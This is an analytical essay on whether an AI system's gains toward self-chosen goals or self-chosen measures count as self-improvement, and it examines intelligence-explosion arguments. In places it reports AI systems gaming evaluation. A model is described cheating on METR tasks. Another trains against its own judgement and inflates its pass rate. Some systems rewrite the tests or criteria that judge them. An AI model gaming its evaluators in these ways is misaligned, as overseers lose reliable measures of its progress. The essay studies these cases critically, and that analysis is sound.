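# Does improvement toward self-chosen goals count as self-improvement?

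## What it means to say that a system has improved itself

Self-improvement, in computer science, is a process in which a program changes itself and afterwards performs better. The idea is about as old as the field. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed building a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing an adult mind from scratch. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, and that those machines could design better ones again. He called this outcome an "intelligence explosion", and the term now refers to the hypothesis that machines able to design better machines would set off a rapid, self-feeding rise in ability. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively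 Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) collects these early statements. Yampolskiy knew of no working program of this kind at the time.

Parts of the process have since become ordinary engineering. Language models revise their own answers, train on data they generated, and rewrite the code that surrounds them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers on such systems from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them from 2026. It also cites Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as reporting that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, while people still chose which problems to work on.

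Some systems now do part of that choosing too. They invent their own exercises, pick their own objectives, or rewrite the tests that determine which changes to keep. Such a system can show steady gains by standards that it set for itself. Whether those gains are improvement in any sense independent of those standards depends partly on what the systems do and partly on what "improvement" means.

### The parts of a measure

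Suppose a program plays chess and poker against a fixed set of opponents and wins 60 games in 100 at each. It rewrites some of its own code, and now it wins 80 at chess and 50 at poker. Whether it has improved depends on how it is scored. If the two games count equally, its score rises from 60 to 65. If poker counts three times as much as chess, because the owner makes a living from poker, the score falls from 60 to 57.5. If only the weaker game counts, it falls from 60 to 50. And if the new version takes ten times as long over each chess move, a strict time limit might wipe out the gain at chess.

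Each of these answers is correct under a different measure, meaning a rule for scoring a system. A measure specifies which tasks count, how to score each one, how to combine the scores, and what resources the system may use (time, memory, computing power, number of attempts). Anyone who claims that a system has improved must also specify which earlier and later states they are comparing.

Whether a system appears to have improved can depend on which tasks it is tested on, when it is tested, and what resources it has. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, coded the evidence in 114 studies of systems that propose and keep changes to themselves, 90 of which describe their own system as recursively self-improving. In one experiment in their collection, a harness (the prompts, tools and control code around a language model) was rewritten. The version that scored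 highest on the tasks that guided the rewriting, at 92.8, averaged 40.3 on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, within a point of the original harness. Another system, DataFoundry, did best after two rounds of change. A third round lowered its score on finance tasks from 66.1 to 58.3, so whether its last reported change was a gain depends on where the reporting stops. A system with more resources can make more attempts, which will often produce a better answer with no change in skill. Only 33 of the 90 studies compared their system with an alternative that had the same budget but did not propose and keep changes to itself.

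Some definitions of self-improvement require a comparison. The robotics paper *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) counts a gain as self-improvement only when it is measured against a control lineage, a parallel line of versions kept for comparison. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) states the condition as an inequality, J(L′) > J(L), where L is the system before the change, L′ is the system that a procedure produces from L under a fixed budget, and J is the score. Both systems are scored with the same J. If the system replaces J with another rule while changing from L to L′, the two scores are on different scales, and comparing them no longer shows whether L′ is better than L.

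The chess and poker puzzle comes from Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. He allows two narrow senses in which a program clearly gets better. It can solve the same problems with less time or memory, or do the same job with fewer errors. He argues that neither sense carries over to a general system, because a gain in one area may come with a loss in another. "No change is strictly an improvement", he writes; there is always a trade-off.

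Taken literally, the remark is too strong, since a program that gives the same outputs in half the time has lost nothing that most people would care about. But it is nearly true if any task can count. For any change in behaviour, one can write a task that only the old behaviour passes, such as answering exactly as the old version did. "Better at everything" therefore depends on someone deciding what "everything" includes. Yampolskiy himself proposes looking for higher general intelligence, which IQ tests for machines might approximate, but that measure also has its own tasks and weights.

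### Modification, improvement and recursion

Writers on the subject use one vocabulary for several different things. Self-modification is any change that a system makes to itself, with no claim that the change is for the better. Yampolskiy gives the example of a computer virus that rewrites its code so that detection software will not recognise it. The code looks different and does what it did before. (On a measure that counts escapes from detection, of course, the virus may have done very well.)

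A system improves itself when it modifies itself and then scores higher on a stated measure. For example, a program that makes other programs faster can be run on its own source code. In Yampolskiy's illustrative figures, the first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more passes it would stop changing. Each speedup is a real improvement on the measure of speed, even though the gains eventually stop.

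Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement that also makes the system better at producing its next improvement. Yampolskiy excludes a system that simply buys more memory, because it runs better but is no better at improving itself, though one that engineers a faster kind of memory might qualify. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), no deployed system had convincingly achieved recursive self-improvement as of July 2026.

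Some definitions of self-improvement include no score. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improvement as an update that the system brings about itself. The agent runs, the run yields a signal such as a critique or a test result, and an update rule turns that signal into a lasting change in the model or in the software around it. The formula doesn't require the new agent to do better at anything, so an agent that permanently ruined itself would satisfy it. Ren, Chen and colleagues surely don't mean that, since they refer elsewhere to capability gains and discuss at length how to evaluate them, but the formula by itself defines self-modification. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the paper, designed a stricter system in 2003, the Gödel machine, which has a built-in measure of improvement. It rewrites part of itself only after proving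 that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward.

The word "recursive" can also be used without a measure of improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines recursion by whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about, but the change could make that process worse. A distinction from Duan and colleagues, which appears in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), addresses this problem. Recursion is structural when an inherited change controls a later round, and effective when it yields better successors under comparable budgets and independent assessment.

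Effective recursion is hard to show, because the system and the part of it that proposes changes (its "improver") usually change together. Gains may shrink because the system is nearing the top of its scale, even while the improver gets better. They may also grow because a fixed improver has reached a state that is easier to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend a swap test, which gives the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and budget and compares the scores of the successors they produce. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 4 made such a comparison. The AIDE² project compared an agent found by its own search with one engineered by people, starting both from the same point. The two arms finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

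"Self" is the least troublesome of the words. Yampolskiy asks what has improved if most of the source code has changed after a few generations. He suggests the term "recursive source-code improvement" to avoid the puzzle, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" to mean only that the process refers back to itself. Either usage works, because a measure can compare two programs whether or not they count as the same individual.

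Self-improvement is hard to define without a fixed measure. Yampolskiy reports a formal definition by Mahoney in which a goal is a function G that assigns a number to each output. A program is recursively self-improving with respect to G if each version writes the next and each improves on the last with respect to that same G. The definition does not cover a program that changes G along the way.

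### The observer outside the system

Someone or something has to apply the measure. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, makes this explicit. He starts from a closed system, one that receives no new information from outside while it changes. Within it is an agent, which has inputs and outputs and also changes over time. Outside it stands an observer, who assesses how well the agent performs. If performance keeps rising, Schaul calls the pair of system and observer an "improvement process". The process is self-improvement if, in addition, the agent's outputs influence what it learns from later. (He calls it recursive when those outputs are of the same kind as the inputs and return as inputs, which is a different requirement from getting better at getting better.)

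The observer can watch the agent work. If the tasks of interest do not come up inside the system, the observer can test a copy of the agent on them, which leaves the original untouched.

Because the term "improvement process" applies to an agent and an observer together, improvement is not a property of the agent alone. The same agent with the same history may form an improvement process with one observer but not with another who uses a different measure.

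Schaul's own example shows how easily the measure of improvement can change. The agent writes mathematical proofs, a program checks them, and the agent earns one point for each new proof of a statement on a given list. It may also write its own lemmas and store them for later use. The observer's measure is whether anyone has found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. By that measure, the agent makes no progress until it succeeds. Schaul nevertheless says that the agent "self-improves" in the years before then, presumably because the share of listed statements it can prove goes up. That description is sensible, but it relies on a different measure from the observer's.

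Schaul argues that without feedback, a system can modify itself but not improve itself. Learning needs a signal that favours some changes over others. In a closed system, that signal cannot come from the observer's scores, because nothing from outside gets in, so the agent must learn from stand-ins inside the system, such as a reward function or a critic. Without such a signal, the agent keeps changing, but nothing steers the changes toward what the observer values. If the signal favours something else, the agent gets better at the wrong thing and cannot notice, because it can use feedback to correct its behaviour but not to correct the feedback itself. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a 2026 experiment by Chenyu Zhou in which a language model trained against its own judgement of its answers. The share of answers it passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that matched a hidden answer key stayed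 at 0.20.

Schaul's conclusion goes a little beyond his definition, which requires only that performance keep rising. A run of blind changes could raise performance by luck, and the observer would have to record the gain. His conclusion is better read as the claim that without feedback, nothing makes a rise likely or keeps it going.

The observer assesses the system from outside the improvement process. The evaluator is the component that produces scores during the process, which may be a test suite, a model, or a person. The verdict is the judgement of whether a goal has been met, and either the system or something outside it may make that judgement. EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s, rewrote its own rules of thumb for solving problems. Ren and colleagues recount Schmidhuber's criticism that its success owed much to its user, who interpreted the results and weeded out unproductive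 rules. The user was part of the evaluator, and the system was not closed.

### What a system can choose for itself

A system that sets its own tasks may be choosing any of three things, and they have very different consequences.

A system may choose its own practice tasks while something else fixes the goal. In self-play, a program plays both sides of a game, so it can generate as much experience as needed, but the rules determine who wins. Schaul's theorem prover writes its own lemmas but earns points only for proving statements on a list it did not write. Chen, Wang and Qu describe training in which a model proposes problems and then solves them, starting from no outside data. However odd the exercises, an observer can test the program before and after training on the same measure, and badly chosen exercises will show up in the results.

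A system may also choose its own goal, which is a task or objective that no designer or user selects for it. Schaul considers an agent that decides which game to play and when to switch, and one that writes new games for itself, each with its own scoring rule. These games are still practice if a set of tasks representing the observer's interests is used to decide which ones to keep. Without such a set, the agent's only aim is to play the games well. Schaul concedes that choosing and writing games lacks the well-defined feedback of any single game, and he leaves open whether a substitute, such as the agent's own rate of learning, would keep the agent on course.

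Lastly, the system may choose how its own success is measured. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call a change to the evaluator or to the definition of success a criterion change. They found one in 14 of the 90 studies that describe themselves as recursively self-improving, and 8 of those 14 reported no fixed outside reference to govern the changes. The counts are rough because a language model did the first reading. When a human coder checked a random sample, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of the 177 disagreements. Chen, Wang and Qu see the field's central division as between bounded self-refinement, which works against a fixed external evaluator, and an open-ended kind, in which the system also modifies the criteria. Without a fixed reference outside the system, the open-ended process is not guaranteed to converge.

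A system's goal and the measure used to score it can change independently. If a program gives up poker to concentrate on chess, its goal is new, but its owner can still score it by averaging the two games. If a program still aims to write accurate summaries but replaces the judge that rates them, its measure is new. Lists of what a system may change often group goals and measures with the choice of exercises. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), for example, groups changes to the objective, the curriculum and the selection criterion as "meta-level" updates. This is reasonable when the issue is whether the machinery of improvement has changed, but it obscures the point at issue here, since a new curriculum does not affect how old and new versions are compared.

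When the goal changes, that comparison is open to dispute. The program that dropped poker may have got worse by the owner's average, but by its own standard it has stopped wasting effort, so someone has to decide whose standard applies. When the measure changes, the problem arises before anyone chooses a standard, because the scores before and after measure different things. Some of the rise may be drift, the amount by which scores can shift because the measure changed and not the system. One precaution is to check a changing evaluator against an anchor, a fixed set of items with known answers.

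Forbidding systems to choose their goals and measures would avoid the difficulty but expose them to what Chen, Wang and Qu call frame lock-in, in which a system with honest evaluators and stable training keeps pursuing an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. The other failures they list show up in quantities that the system already tracks, for example as a narrowing range of tasks. Frame lock-in does not, because detecting it requires judging the objective by criteria other than the system's own.

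### Two answers

On one view, a gain by a self-set standard is a gain only relative to that standard. The chess and poker program can raise its average from 65 to 80 by dropping poker from the list, without playing either game better, and nobody would call that improvement. Proponents argue that less obvious cases differ only in how hard the trick is to see, because a system that can choose its own standard can always find one by which it has advanced, which makes the advance uninformative to anyone who has not adopted that standard.

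The rival view is that others must accept some of these gains, whoever set the standard, because even a person who did not choose the goal, and may not care about it, could deny the gain only by denying a fact. Suppose the theorem prover picks a conjecture that no person asked about and proves it, and an independent checker confirms the proof. Or suppose a system adds an ability of its own choosing and keeps all the old ones. PowerPlay, an early design that *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) mentions as a precursor, works this way. It proposes new problems to itself while preserving its solutions to earlier ones.

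The obvious reply is that these facts don't establish that the system improved. The theorem now has a proof, but the claim that proving it made the system better seems to need a measure on which theorems of that sort count. The second view therefore has to either find gains that count on all, or nearly all, of the measures a reasonable observer might hold, or explain why a system's reasons for changing its standard could give anyone else reason to accept the new one.

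One reported case partly supports each side. Chen, Wang and Qu describe A-Evolve-Training, an automated system that ran the later stages of training a language model for several weeks with no person in the loop. Partway through, its internal score was reaching record highs while its results on an external target did not improve. The system revised its search so that a high internal score counted against a candidate. This change to its own standard looks like an improvement to almost anyone, because they can judge it against an external target that the system did not choose. If a system replaced that target too, outsiders would need some other reason to agree that it had improved.

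## Where arguments for an intelligence explosion fix the measure

The argument for an intelligence explosion predates any system that could replace its own standard of success. Its proponents asked whether machines could keep designing better machines, and assumed that "better" meant the same thing at every step. Some of their conclusions require only that machines can be ranked from worse to better, but the claim that growth would speed up requires much more than a ranking.

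### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argues that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

A machine that meets the definition beats the best person at every activity, so it ranks above people however an observer weights those activities. But the definition doesn't rank the second machine against the first, which designed it, because both surpass every person at everything. If the second machine designs better circuits but writes worse proofs, whether it is better depends on how much circuits and proofs count.

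In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies a step that Good leaves out. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is no better than the best machine that people can design. But it is a better designer than people, so it can design something better than the best human design, and therefore better than itself. The reasoning works if all machines can be ranked in a single order. If machines rank differently on circuits than on proofs, there may be no single best human design to beat.

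The word "explosion" implies speed, but Good's argument gives no rate. Eliezer Yudkowsky later recast the argument as a question about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability a system gains by using its ability to improve itself. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a hypothesis of this kind must specify a quantity before claiming that it will grow at an accelerating rate and bring about a break in human history. Good's quantity is intelligence, but he doesn't say how to measure it.

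### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers turns the argument into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

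1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise applies only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers calls anything that stops them a "defeater", and his examples include war, legal bans and lack of interest.

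He acknowledges that the argument makes sense only if intelligence can be compared between systems. For now, he assumes a measure that gives every possible system a value. He also stipulates that only behaviour counts toward intelligence, and that a system that merely runs faster has not become more intelligent.

AI+ requires this measure only to give a ranking, but AI++ requires it to give distances, because the gap between a mouse and the cleverest person has to be comparable with the gap between that person and a machine. Ranking the machine above the person and the person above the mouse doesn't show how large either gap is.

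Premise 2 rests on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent systems. His counterexample is brain emulation, which copies a brain's workings in software. Engineers could keep making emulations more faithful without making them more intelligent, since a perfect copy of an average brain is only as intelligent as an average person. Greater fidelity would improve the method by one measure, but in this premise, too, improvement means producing more intelligent systems.

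For premise 3, Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and he writes δ for the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is created by AIₙ and exceeds it in intelligence by at least δ. If every system in the sequence can create the next, the sequence eventually reaches AI++.

Adding up the steps this way requires using the same measure at each step. The made-up scores below, for three machines that each design the next, show what can happen when the measure changes.

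| Machine | Chess | Poker | Average, games weighted equally | Average, poker counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 45 | 62.5 | 53.75 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 55 | 57.5 |

Machine A weights chess and poker equally and designs B, which is better by that measure. B decides that poker matters more and designs C, which is better than B by the new measure. B and C each improve on their maker by that maker's standard, yet C plays worse chess than A and no better poker. Chalmers avoids this result by holding the measure constant.

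### Why acceleration depends on the scale

Even when everyone agrees on the order of the machines, the shape of the growth depends on how the scale spaces them. If successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8, the gains get larger at each step. If the scale instead uses the base-2 logarithm of those scores, the same machines score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the gains are equal.

Ordinary ways of reporting a result can differ just as much. Suppose the first machine fails every task and each later generation fails half as often as the one before. One laboratory might report the average number of tasks per failure, another the number of times the failure rate has halved, and a third the share of tasks solved.

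| Generation | Tasks per failure | Halvings of the failure rate | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 93.75% |

The number of tasks per failure grows explosively, the number of times the failure rate has halved grows steadily, and the share of tasks solved levels off below 100%. A journalist who saw only the tasks per failure and one who saw only the share solved could write opposite stories about the same machines.

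A claim that depends only on order is unaffected by any rescaling of this kind. Examples are the claims that each machine outranks its maker, that generation 3 outranks a particular human expert, and that it did so in a particular year. Another is the suggestion that self-improvement takes off only above some threshold of ability. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, wonders whether a sped-up machine with an IQ of 100 would merely get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially. The threshold's place in the order does not depend on the spacing of the scale, but whether the improvement is exponential does.

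Claims about acceleration, diminishing returns and doubling can fail when intelligence is rescaled in a way that preserves only order, and so can Chalmers's comparison with the mouse. Some of these claims remain true under milder changes, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which doesn't affect which of two rises in temperature is larger. The conversion does change ratios, since 20 degrees Celsius is twice 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A claim that intelligence has doubled therefore requires a scale with a meaningful zero as well as meaningful distances.

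Chalmers writes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled one, "perhaps a logarithmic measure". He therefore admits only measures that agree well enough with intuitive ones. He also suggests treating δ as a ratio and defining AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. The number of generations needed then depends heavily on the scale. If scores start at 2 and double with each generation, a hundredfold rise takes 7 generations. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same machines start at 1 and rise by 1 each generation, so a hundredfold rise takes 99.

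I doubt that intuition can settle which scale is right. People agree that Einstein was more intelligent than a mouse, but I know of no intuition about how many times more. IQ points do not help much, because an IQ score gives a person's place within a human population, and the size of a point has no clear meaning far above anyone tested.

The same uncertainty affects the *proportionality thesis*, which Chalmers regards as the most crucial assumption in the argument. The thesis holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers notes that it might fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation brings 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%. Yampolskiy raises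 the related question of whether to count improvement in absolute terms or as a percentage of the system's current score. A system that goes from 100 to 110 to 120 gains the same amount twice, but its percentage gain falls from 10% to about 9%.

In support of the thesis, Chalmers observes that the difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, while the difference between what they designed (a computer, and nothing of importance) is large. But this compares a gap in ability with a gap in the importance of inventions, and there is no common unit for comparing their sizes. The example does suggest that a little more ability can matter a great deal, but it is weak evidence that a 10% gain in design ability would produce a machine with a further gain of at least 10%.

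Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, objected that a series of increases can continue forever and still approach a limit if each is much smaller than the last. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers points out that his definitions require each step to be at least δ. But whether a sequence of machines meets this requirement can depend on the scale. If δ is the size of the first step, the machines in the table above meet the requirement when measured by tasks per failure but not when measured by share of tasks solved.

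### Any self-amplifying capacity will do

Chalmers offers a fallback argument for readers who doubt that general intelligence exists. It starts with any capacity G, such as programming ability, that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it. He then considers a capacity H that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning. If people can create systems with more G than they have themselves, and if enough G always brings more H, then, unless something prevents it, G will explode "and H will explode with it".

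He makes this precise with a few definitions. A parameter is a function that gives each system a positive number, and it measures a capacity if it ranks systems in the order in which they have that capacity. G′(x) is the highest value of G in any system that x could create. G *strictly tracks* another parameter H if, whenever system *a* has more G than system *b*,

H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

G is self-amplifying for a starting system if that system can create one with more G than it has, and if G strictly tracks G′, the capacity to create systems with G, among all the systems that descend from it. Strict tracking means that when G is multiplied by some factor, G′ is multiplied by at least that factor. So if the first system creates a second with δ times its own G, the second can create a third with at least δ times the second's G, and the same holds at every later step. If each generation adds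 10%, G grows a hundredfold in 49 generations.

The proof is valid, but whether it applies still depends on the choice of scale. By Chalmers's definition, G and the logarithm of G measure the same capacity, because they rank systems identically. Suppose every system can create one with twice its own G, and take two systems with G of 2 and 4. They can create systems with G of 4 and 8, so doubling G doubles G′ and strict tracking holds. In base-2 logarithms, the two systems score 1 and 2, and the systems they can create score 2 and 3. Doubling the score now raises the score of the created system by only half, so strict tracking fails. Whether a capacity counts as "self-amplifying" therefore depends on how it is numbered. Chalmers remarks in passing that one might also require degrees of the parameter to correspond to degrees of the capacity "in some formal or intuitive sense". The argument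 depends largely on that requirement, and he doesn't say what would meet it.

The link from G to H is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. Chalmers asks only that G *loosely track* H, which means that some level of G guarantees any given level of H, however much G that takes. Suppose H is the base-2 logarithm of the base-2 logarithm of G, and G starts at 2 and doubles every generation. H then reaches 10 in roughly the thousandth generation and 20 in roughly the millionth. This satisfies the premise, and H eventually passes every level, but few people would call that an explosion. When Chalmers counts the generations needed for H, he adds a further assumption. For example, if a thousandfold rise in G brings a hundredfold rise in H, then H rises a hundredfold after 73 generations that each add 10% to G.

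Chalmers says that whether the correlation holds is an empirical matter. He finds it more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy, and he warns that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. In a small example from Chen, Zhu and Zheng's collection, a rewritten harness did far better on the tasks that guided its rewriting than on unfamiliar ones.

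Chalmers weakens the condition in two ways. The correlation between G and H only has to hold within some type of system that we can build, and G only has to track the capacity to *create* systems with H. A brilliant designer may not be happy itself, but it may know how to make happy systems. Yampolskiy observes that the same reasoning would allow an explosion of funniness. With the second change, the designers must also decide to make such systems, and a designer that picks its own goals may decide not to.

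The fallback still lets assessors choose H and keep measuring it whatever the machines decide to pursue. They do not need to agree on a definition of intelligence or accept the machines' own account of their progress, but they must keep G and H the same throughout. Chalmers defines a system's descendants as a sequence with ever-increasing values of G, so a machine that starts designing successors for some other capacity has left the sequence.

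### What would explode

An explosion of speed is easier to state than an explosion of intelligence because speed has a natural unit. A machine that is twice as fast finishes the same job in half the time. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers. Once machines do the designing, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. All the doublings would fit into four years if physical limits did not intervene.

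It is less clear that speed should count as intelligence. Hall estimated that ten years after the arrival of human-level AI, hardware of the same cost would run the same software 1,000 times as fast as a person thinks, fast enough to read a book in a second and complete a college course in ten minutes. He finds it hard not to regard such a machine as strictly more powerful than a human, but he keeps its speed separate from the question of whether its ability to learn has a limit. The fast machine scores higher than a slower one running the same software if the measure sets deadlines, but they score the same if it allows unlimited time.

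In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a commentary on Chalmers's article, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence and compares what participants and outside observers would experience. If a simulated society speeds up together with its environment, its members notice nothing because their clocks have sped up too, while people outside see it race ahead. Hutter also considers whether intelligence has an upper bound. It does on the formal measure that he and Shane Legg had proposed, so an agent could come ever closer to the maximum score without exceeding it. Chalmers nonetheless counts Hutter among the four commentators who wholeheartedly think a singularity likely.

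A dispute between Chalmers and Selmer Bringsjord is also largely about the measure. Bringsjord argues that superintelligence is out of reach for ordinary computers because they cannot create machines that compute more than a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can. Chalmers replies that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, so a machine could be far more intelligent than Einstein and still belong to it. On Bringsjord's measure, only a new kind of computation would count as progress. Chalmers objects that this measure is too far from the ordinary notion of intelligence to bear on his argument. He is right that it is far from the ordinary notion, but his case against Bringsjord depends on using that notion as the measure.

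### Two models that state their measure

Recent formal work is more explicit about the measure. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models an AI research system that includes people and computers as well as AI models. He defines the system's capability, *x*, by how far the minimum cost of a stable panel of tasks has fallen. The weight of each task, the tolerated level of error and the prices of resources are held constant. For each task, he divides the minimum cost at the start by the minimum cost now and takes the natural logarithm. The weighted average of these logarithms is *x*, so it rises by 0.69 each time the cost of every task halves. He calls *x* "a local coordinate for research capability, not a universal scalar measure of intelligence".

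In the model, stronger AI raises the productivity of research, while further progress becomes harder to make. Burtsev writes *a* for the extra research productivity that a small gain in capability could bring, and χ for the fraction of it that survives testing and integration and reaches the next system. σ is the rate at which direct progress gets harder as capability rises. He then compares them in one ratio:

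R = χa / σ.

The effects of a small gain grow from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. The ratio does not depend on the baseline amount of research, so buying more computing power can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Burtsev's reference case sets σ at 2/(1 − *x*), where *x* = 1 is the effective limit of the current research approach. If χa stays at 5, R starts at 2.5 and falls to 1 when *x* reaches 0.6 and to 0.5 at 0.8, so self-amplification can end well before the limit.

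Burtsev states his scale, and whether progress is speeding up depends on it. Suppose costs have halved 0, 1, 1.9 and 2.7 times by the ends of successive years. Progress counted in halvings is slowing, but a dollar buys 1, 2, 3.7 and 6.5 times the original amount of work, so the yearly gains in work per dollar are increasing. Whether R exceeds 1 also depends on the scale. If capability is the cost ratio itself and not its logarithm, growth gets a boost that offsets one unit of σ, and R becomes χa / (σ − 1), ignoring the delay between a gain and its return to research. With χa at 1.5 and σ at 2, R is 0.75 on Burtsev's scale and 1.5 on the other, so the same system counts as damped on one and self-amplifying on the other. This is not an error in the model, but "self-amplifying" has a definite meaning only when *x* is defined.

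*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) relies less on the choice of performance scale. Its central quantity is *grasp*, the performance a system can reach at each budget of computational work, given a fixed allowance of information about the task. One system's grasp dominates another's if the first system can reach every level of performance that the second can, with no more work. Stretching or compressing the performance scale doesn't change which systems dominate which. However, some pairs of systems can't be ranked. If one chess engine plays better with a little computation and another plays better with a lot, neither dominates.

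Sunehag also fixes the boundary of the system. A language model often runs inside a controller program that writes prompts, checks answers and tries again. The controller's prompts and checks count as the system's own work if the boundary includes the controller, and as outside help if it includes only the model. A comparison that moved the boundary halfway through would mix the two.

He treats producing a better system as a task like any other. *Recursive gain* occurs when a system helps to build a successor that needs less work than its producer did for a comparable improvement, or that achieves more than its producer with the same resources and information. The outer evaluation stays fixed, and each successor is compared with its actual producer. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along the sequence. Deciding which improvements are comparable still takes judgement.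 Going from 60% to 70% on a test and going from 80% to 90% are both gains of ten points, but the first removes a quarter of the remaining failures and the second removes half.

Whether progress is accelerating also depends on whether it is measured against time, human effort or computation. Sunehag points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each comparable improvement takes more total work, provided that the amount of work grows fast enough. As AI agents take over coding and experiments, each improvement can take more computation but less human effort. Progress would then be speeding up per researcher and slowing down per unit of computation. It is often unclear which rate an announcement that "AI progress is accelerating" refers to.

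### One model, three time horizons

Published measurements already show how much a scoring rule can matter. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Such attempts can be counted as failures, counted as successes, or left out. METR did not consider the figures robust.

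The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, though the model is the same. If time horizons doubled every four months, a difference that large would amount to about a year and a half of progress. The rule can also change how models rank. A rival that never cheated and had a horizon of 30 hours would beat Sol under the strictest rule and lose to it under the others. If OpenAI trained the next version to cheat less, its horizon might fall under the lenient rule and rise under the strict one.

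The strict rule is defensible because people who assign a task want it done as they specified. But a cheating attempt may also reveal skill at finding weaknesses in software, which matters to anyone worried about computer security. The right rule depends on what the observer wants to know, but a comparison over time must apply the same rule to both versions.

Who applies the rule also matters. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of automated research in which the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. As the company noted, its own models made the ratings, so the evaluator comes from the same family of systems as the subject. A jump that large is unlikely to come from the raters alone, but outsiders cannot tell from the headline figures how much a different rater would have credited to Claude.

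### In defence of a fixed measure

A defender of the explosion argument can accept most of this and still think a fixed measure is a reasonable idealisation, because any comparison over time has to hold something constant. Statisticians track inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods, even though people's purchases change, and Burtsev's stable panel of tasks works in much the same way. The figures can be useful even though other baskets would give different ones, as long as the statisticians say what is in the basket.

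The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that any measure of intelligence devised by people would be too human-centred. Chalmers replies that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still be enormously significant. He also needs the proportionality thesis to hold only for a limited class of systems, and only for enough steps to reach superintelligence.

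This reply works well when the conclusion is about thresholds. If machines come to do every kind of scientific work better and more cheaply than any person, that will matter whether progress up to that point plots as a curve or a straight line. The reply is weaker for claims about the pace of growth, unless someone gives a reason to prefer one scale. There is often a reason for cost, speed and calendar time, because people pay the costs and live through the years. Nobody has yet given a convincing reason for "intelligence" as a bare quantity.

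The idealisation is least helpful when a machine changes what it designs for. In his abstract, Good declines to guess what principles later machines will use to design their successors. A fixed measure can accommodate any design principle, because it scores only the results, but it can't account for a change of purpose. Chalmers discusses "motivational defeaters", such as machines with no inclination to create successors. But a machine might be inclined to build successors that are good at something the measure leaves out. People using the old measure would then see growth stall, even though it had not slowed by the machine's own measure.

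## Choosing a goal and judging whether it has been met

An observer who keeps an old measure may miss a machine's progress toward a new purpose. An observer who adopts the machine's own measure risks seeing improvement where there is none, since almost any change counts as progress on some measure. A sceptic can go further and conclude that meeting a standard the machine chose shows nothing about whether it has improved.

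### The triviality argument

The reasoning behind that conclusion takes five steps:

1. For nearly any change to a system, there is some standard on which the change is a gain.
2. A system that is free to pick its own standard can pick that one.
3. Such a system can therefore claim a gain whatever change it has made.
4. A claim that a system could have made in any case is no evidence of what happened.
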